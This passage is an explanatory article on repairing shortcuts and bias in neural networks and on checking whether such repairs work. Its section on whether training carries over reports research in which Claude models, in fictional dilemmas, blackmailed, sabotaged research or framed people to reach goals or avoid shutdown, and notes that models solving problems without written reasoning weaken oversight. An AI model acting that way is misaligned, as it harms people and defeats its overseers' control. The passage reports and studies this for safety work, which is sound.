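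On the cats and dogs, making the edit too strong by raising r too far made cats the worst group instead of dogs, and raising r further ruined the network. Choosing r requires knowing the groups in at least some images, because Hakemi and colleagues choose it by checking when the worst group changes, yet they present the method as needing no group labels. Finding the weight also takes labelled data. For hair colour, they retrained the copy on 202,599 photographs labelled by sex.

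The method also has trouble with shared features. In a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, the researchers tried to remove each digit in turn and succeeded with all except the digit 3. They suspect that the network recognises a 3 by features that also appear in an 8, so no connection is used only for the 3.

### Whether finding the place helps

Finding the layer where a language model seems to store a fact does not show which layer is best to edit, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The paper located facts with causal tracing, which disturbs the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activity in one place at a time to see where the answer comes back. Edits could succeed even at layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues conclude that locating a fact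 and editing it are separate problems. Tracing had still been useful because it drew attention to the last word of a fact's subject, where edits work better on average than at other words.

Shortcuts in image networks may not have a single location. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided networks into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on clean images and the rest on images with a shortcut. One shortcut was a watermark that nearly always matched the class. In ResNet-18, a common image network, training only the fifth block on clean images prevented 66% of the extra errors that the shortcut caused, and training only the fourth on clean images prevented 46%. The contributions of all six blocks add up to well over 100%, so the blocks must interact. Training a single block on watermarked images and the other five on clean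 ones produced no more than 10% of the extra errors in any of the four types of network.

Early blocks mostly learned to detect the shortcut, while later ones mostly stopped using the proper features. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks contributed most to detecting the watermark, but the fifth contributed most when the shortcut was a link between sex and hair colour. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore recommend choosing layers separately for each dataset and type of network.

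Editing one layer can work even when many layers have contributed to the shortcut, because the edit can block the signal on its way to the output. This may be why single-layer edits succeed as often as they do. It is also a reason to choose a layer by the expected effect of editing it, as Yang and colleagues do, rather than by where the information seems to be.

### Hiring bias in language models

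*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that networks can be repaired with little effort. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias: a short reminder of the law, a warning against discrimination for or against any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about fair hiring.

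With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points on average. Removing the description's passages about diversity made little difference. When the commercial models reasoned before answering, the bias mostly disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also said that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview.

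No instruction was reliably the best. With the warning against discrimination in either direction, Mistral Small's racial gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 11 points with that warning and 5 with the request to check for hidden assumptions. Every realistic prompt contained an instruction, so the results show that the instructions were not enough to eliminate the bias, though they might still have reduced it.

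Karvonen and Marks then edited race and gender together in four open models, at every layer and every word. They used the formula for removing a concept direction, with b set to the midpoint between the two groups. Setting the directions to zero had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The directions came from 116 short, artificial decision scenarios rather than résumés. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured Black applicants, and each gap is an average over the four instructions. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

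| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, realistic prompt | Gap, realistic prompt with edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |

The edit also worked when the prompt described General Motors and demanded selective hiring. It still worked when the researchers replaced names with alumni group membership as the clue to race. Before the edit, Mistral Small favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges over graduates of Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. Afterwards, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory graduates by 1 point.

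These results are impressive for a repair without retraining, but the edit had some side effects that the averages don't show. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, although that is a net difference of only 12 decisions in 222 and may be partly chance. The same model also became much more lenient, which would matter to an employer with a fixed number of interviews. It accepted about 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that alone would not explain why the acceptance rate rose for the group the model already favoured.

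The MMLU scores also don't fully measure the damage to the model's other abilities. A person's sex should not affect whether they get an interview, but it can matter in a medical question, and a small change in an average over many subjects could hide a larger loss on medical questions. It would be safer to apply the edit only when the model is screening résumés. The employer would also need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

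In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They searched for a set of directions in the model's activity that track race. Swapping the activity along these directions between two applications should have the same effect as changing the applicant's name. They measured bias with a score that is 0 if the model makes the same decision for all four racial groups and 50 if it always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

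On university admissions, replacing the activity along these directions with its average over all races lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8, and removing the directions completely lowered it to 2.6. But on hiring, removing them made the model reject everyone, which gives a perfect score of 0. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score on hiring from 8.6 to 20.3, and several other instructions against bias made it reject every applicant.

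The directions that Nguyen and Tan found for admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the same admissions data as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. With Llama, the directions did not usefully reduce bias in any new setting.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every word in models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and removed only one direction each for race and gender. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt, and changed 500 directions in Gemma and 1,000 in Llama. Neither study shows which of these differences matters. An employer who uses such an edit should therefore measure the acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups, and measure both again whenever the application format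 changes.

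## How to tell whether a repair worked

The engineer found the fault by pasting the hospital tag into X-rays and counting the predictions that flipped. She then retrained the classifier on X-rays edited in the same way. If she repeats the test and the predictions no longer flip, she knows that the training had an effect, but she has only weak evidence that the classifier now relies on the lungs. The test was almost certain to improve because she trained the classifier on the same edit, and the classifier may still identify the hospital from something else in the picture.

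### Proxies

A **proxy** is a feature that can stand in for another because the two usually occur together. If an employer deletes every statement of gender from a set of résumés, the first names, hobbies and phrasing remain, and several weak clues can combine into a strong one. If three features each match the applicant's gender 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 90%, of cases. With seven such features, it is right in 97%. Real clues overlap, so they add less. A test that edits only the line stating the gender would find no bias in a model that relies only on the other clues.

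An early demonstration came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for similar words. Researchers had measured the gender bias of a word w by how far it extends along the direction from "she" to "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One repair was to set this number to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, the same operation as removing a concept direction from a network. Another was to train new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could drop. Both repairs scored very well on the formula, but they were designed to do so.

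Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked the repaired embeddings in other ways. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half of them male and half female, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and asked it to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. Guessing would give 50% on both tests:

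| Repair | Sorting, before | Sorting, after | Predicting, before | Predicting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Training new embeddings | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The repairs changed how close each word was to "he" and "she", but hardly changed how close the words were to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn a preference from one of these words and apply it to the rest.

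Some of the remaining similarity comes from the words' meanings. The most female words on one of the lists included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful embedding should keep close together. The results show that a later system could recover gender from the embeddings, which refutes the claim that the repairs had removed it, but they don't show that the system would use it.

### Models that pass the direct test

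Language models can show a similar gap between direct and indirect tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* with standard bias tests, which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed easily. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, the model correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

They then gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 two indirect tests, covering 21 stereotypes with 33,600 prompts. The first test lists some words and asks the model to write one of two group labels next to each. The score is:

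bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science or mathematics. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white", which gave a score of 1.

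In the second test, the model makes a decision. For instance, it writes profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. On each test, the models' answers followed the stereotype to a statistically significant degree for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, it said yes to 91% of questions about whether a female student should study science, and to every question about whether she should study the humanities.

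This is good evidence that direct questions miss associations, but weaker evidence about how a model would treat real applicants. In GPT-4, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt for this analysis, so the first answer could have influenced the second. They had also designed the decisions to mirror the word lists. In newer models, the paired edits of résumés and loan applications mostly shifted decisions in favour of women and minorities, so an association test may not predict even the direction of a bias in decisions.

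In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. After training, the model agreed with negative statements about "black" in 8.1% of its answers to direct questions, down from 49.6%. But in the association test, where 50% would be neutral, it linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons in 91.4% of its answers, up from 64.1%. This increase is harder to interpret because "black" also names a colour.

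Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model tended to represent "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt was ambiguous, and they think this is why its training against racial bias had no effect on those prompts. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal activity for the two words with activity from a phrase about race reduced the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%.

But if the model treats the words as colours, the test may partly measure what people write about colours. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's figure was 38.5%, on the other side of neutral. Someone checking whether alignment had removed racial bias could reach a different verdict depending on whether they used direct questions, colour words or names.

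### Changing the concept inside the network

No list of edits can include every proxy. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, try to avoid the problem by changing the concept in the network's internal activity and leaving the text alone. For gender, they proceed as follows:

1. They collect sentences with masculine and feminine associations and use the model's activity on them to find a concept direction u. Each sentence counts according to how strongly the model itself associates it with one gender.
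2. They remove any statement of gender from the test input, such as a loan application.
3. At one layer, they replace the activity h with h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·u]·u + λ·v. Here h₀ is the average activity on neutral sentences, and v is the direction u scaled so that λ = −1 is strongly masculine and λ = 1 strongly feminine.
4. They run the rest of the network for 11 values of λ from −1 to 1 and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope of the line is the bias score.

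The experiments used open models with seven or eight billion parameters on four tasks. In the judicial task, the model decided whether to convict a defendant, and whether to impose the death penalty, based only on a quotation in either African American or mainstream white English. In the credit task, it rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The other two tasks were university admissions and multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

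On the admissions and medicine tasks, editing the text and changing the model's internal activity both showed little bias, usually less than one percentage point. It is reassuring that the methods don't find bias everywhere. On the other two tasks, the two methods sometimes gave very different results. Changing the stated gender of a loan applicant moved Llama-3.1-8B's rate of "bad" ratings by 0.7 points, while the internal score was 5.1. For Saul-7B, a model specialised in law, changing the defendant's dialect moved the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while the internal score for race was 19.7.

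The two numbers in each pair aren't on the same scale. The text score is a difference between two groups, whereas the internal score is a change per unit of λ, and the size of that unit depends on how the researchers scaled v. Saul-7B's score also fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when they derived the direction from a different set of texts, probably in part because the new direction came from another layer.

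To find out whether the hidden gender bias was real, Cyberey and colleagues went back to ordinary text. They added first names to the loan applications, without stating the gender, and used US birth records to determine how feminine each name was. In this table, a negative number means that the model rated women as bad risks less often than men:

| Model | Stated gender | Internal change | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Names at least about 90% one sex |
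|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the most strongly gendered names had an effect six times as large as the stated gender. For Fin-Llama3-8B, a model specialised in finance, the direction of the names' effect matched the internal result and contradicted the ordinary test. An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have missed both results. However, the effect shrinks quickly once slightly less gendered names are included, so a few names may account for much of it. Names also carry information about age and ethnicity.

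The researchers checked for side effects by measuring how much of the variation in the output each other variable explained:

S = (variance of the average output across the values of that variable) / (total variance of the output)

If changing gender inside the model also disturbed another variable, such as the applicant's credit history, that variable's share should change. For the five most important variables in each model, the shares moved by at most 0.01. They moved by up to 0.02 when the text stated a gender and by up to 0.07 when it included names.

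A more basic objection is that an internal change may put the network into a state that no real input produces, just as a grey square makes an X-ray unlike any in the training data. Keeping λ within the range found in ordinary sentences helps, but those sentences weren't loan applications, and a normal amount of "femininity" may still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the network's activity. The direction may also include more than gender, since the sentences used to find it expressed stereotyped traits.

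The judicial task suggests that this objection matters. When the text said that the defendant was black, all four models convicted 6 to 15 points less often than when it said the defendant was white. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards "black", all four convicted more often. A user who typed that prompt would get the text result, so the internal result can't replace it. Internal tests are best used to identify possible biases. The auditor should then look for real inputs that produce them, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names.

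An engineer who has repaired a network by removing a concept direction needs to repeat the internal test with a new direction derived from other data. If she uses the same direction, the repair may cancel the change she makes in the test, so that the network appears to have no bias.

### Whether training carries over

A repair can fail to carry over to new situations even when no proxy is involved. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model could reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text and measured how often it then misbehaved on average across the three tests:

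| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The last two repairs did equally well on this test, but training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on the audit, although its training data was much less like the original test. In that data, the user has to decide what to do and the AI only gives advice, so the model could not improve on the original test by learning what to do in one type of story.

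The released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

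Kutasov and colleagues also point out that training on the test does little to reduce misbehaviour but makes it harder to detect, because the developer loses a test that used to reveal it. They still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as one particular jailbreak. The classifier's reliance on the hospital tag would be a narrow fault if the tag were its only way of recognising the hospital. If it has many other ways, training on pasted tags would leave those in place.

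Anthropic also hopes to learn more about the effects of training by studying its models' internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company increasingly needs such research, partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment and partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore becoming a less reliable way to check a repair.

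### A protocol for checking a repair

The engineer should plan her checks before she starts the repair, because she has to keep some edits and images out of it. She needs five checks:

1. **New kinds of edit.** If she used pasted tags for the repair, she can test it by cropping the borders, matching the contrast between hospitals or moving the tag to another corner. For a language model, she could change names, hobbies and phrasing after a repair that used stated gender.
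2. **A shifted test set.** The tag and every other suspected shortcut should be unrelated to the diagnosis.
3. **Worst-group accuracy.** She should form the groups from the diagnosis and all the suspected shortcuts, not just the one she repaired.
4. **General ability.** For the classifier, this means accuracy on different types of pneumonia and patient. For a language model, it means broad tests of knowledge and skill, as well as simple totals such as the share of applicants it accepts.
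5. **A comparison network.** She should run every check on a similar network that never had the fault.

These invented results show why she needs more than the original test. The comparison network learned from X-rays in which neither the tag nor the scanner border was related to the diagnosis:

| Check | Before the repair | After the repair | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flip when the tag changes | 87% | 1% | 1% |
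| Predictions that flip when the border changes | 5% | 49% | 1% |
| Accuracy on ordinary local images | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the shifted test set | 55% | 69% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 10% | 45% | 84% |

The first row suggests a complete success. The second shows that the classifier now relies on the border, and the last two show how much this matters. Without the comparison network, the engineer might have been satisfied with the improvement from 55% to 69%, or blamed the remaining errors on difficult images. The local accuracy is also a warning, because the repaired classifier does better on local images than a network that has to rely on the lungs, so it may be using information from outside them.

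The engineer can also test the lungs and their surroundings separately. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract a network's accuracy on images that show only the shortcut from its accuracy on images that show only the proper object. A positive difference means the network does better with the object. Because such images are unlike those networks are usually trained on, she should run this test on the comparison network too. A better-looking heat map can't replace these checks, since training can improve explanations more than behaviour.

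Showing that a repair worked also takes enough test data. If no prediction flips in n paired edits, the true flip rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred pairs without a flip therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. For worst-group accuracy, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of images in that group. At 80% accuracy, this is about 11 points with 50 images and 4 points with 400. Some of the repair experiments on scarce data had groups with only two validation images, which is almost no evidence of the group's true accuracy.

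The comparison network is often the hardest part to get. The engineer can train one if she has X-rays without the shortcut, but few people could train a second large language model just to check a repair. The nearest substitute is a version of the same model from before the training stage that introduced the fault. Sun and colleagues could attribute the changes in Llama 3 to alignment because they had the pre-alignment version. If no such version exists, the engineer can plant a similar fault in a copy of a smaller model, repair it in the same way and compare the result with the untouched original. This tests the repair method, but not the model she wants to use.

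Held-out tests also become less informative once they have guided a repair. If the border test fails and the engineer responds by training on images with altered borders, passing that test later is weaker evidence that the repair worked. She should reserve at least one kind of edit and one set of images for a final check, done only after she has stopped making changes.
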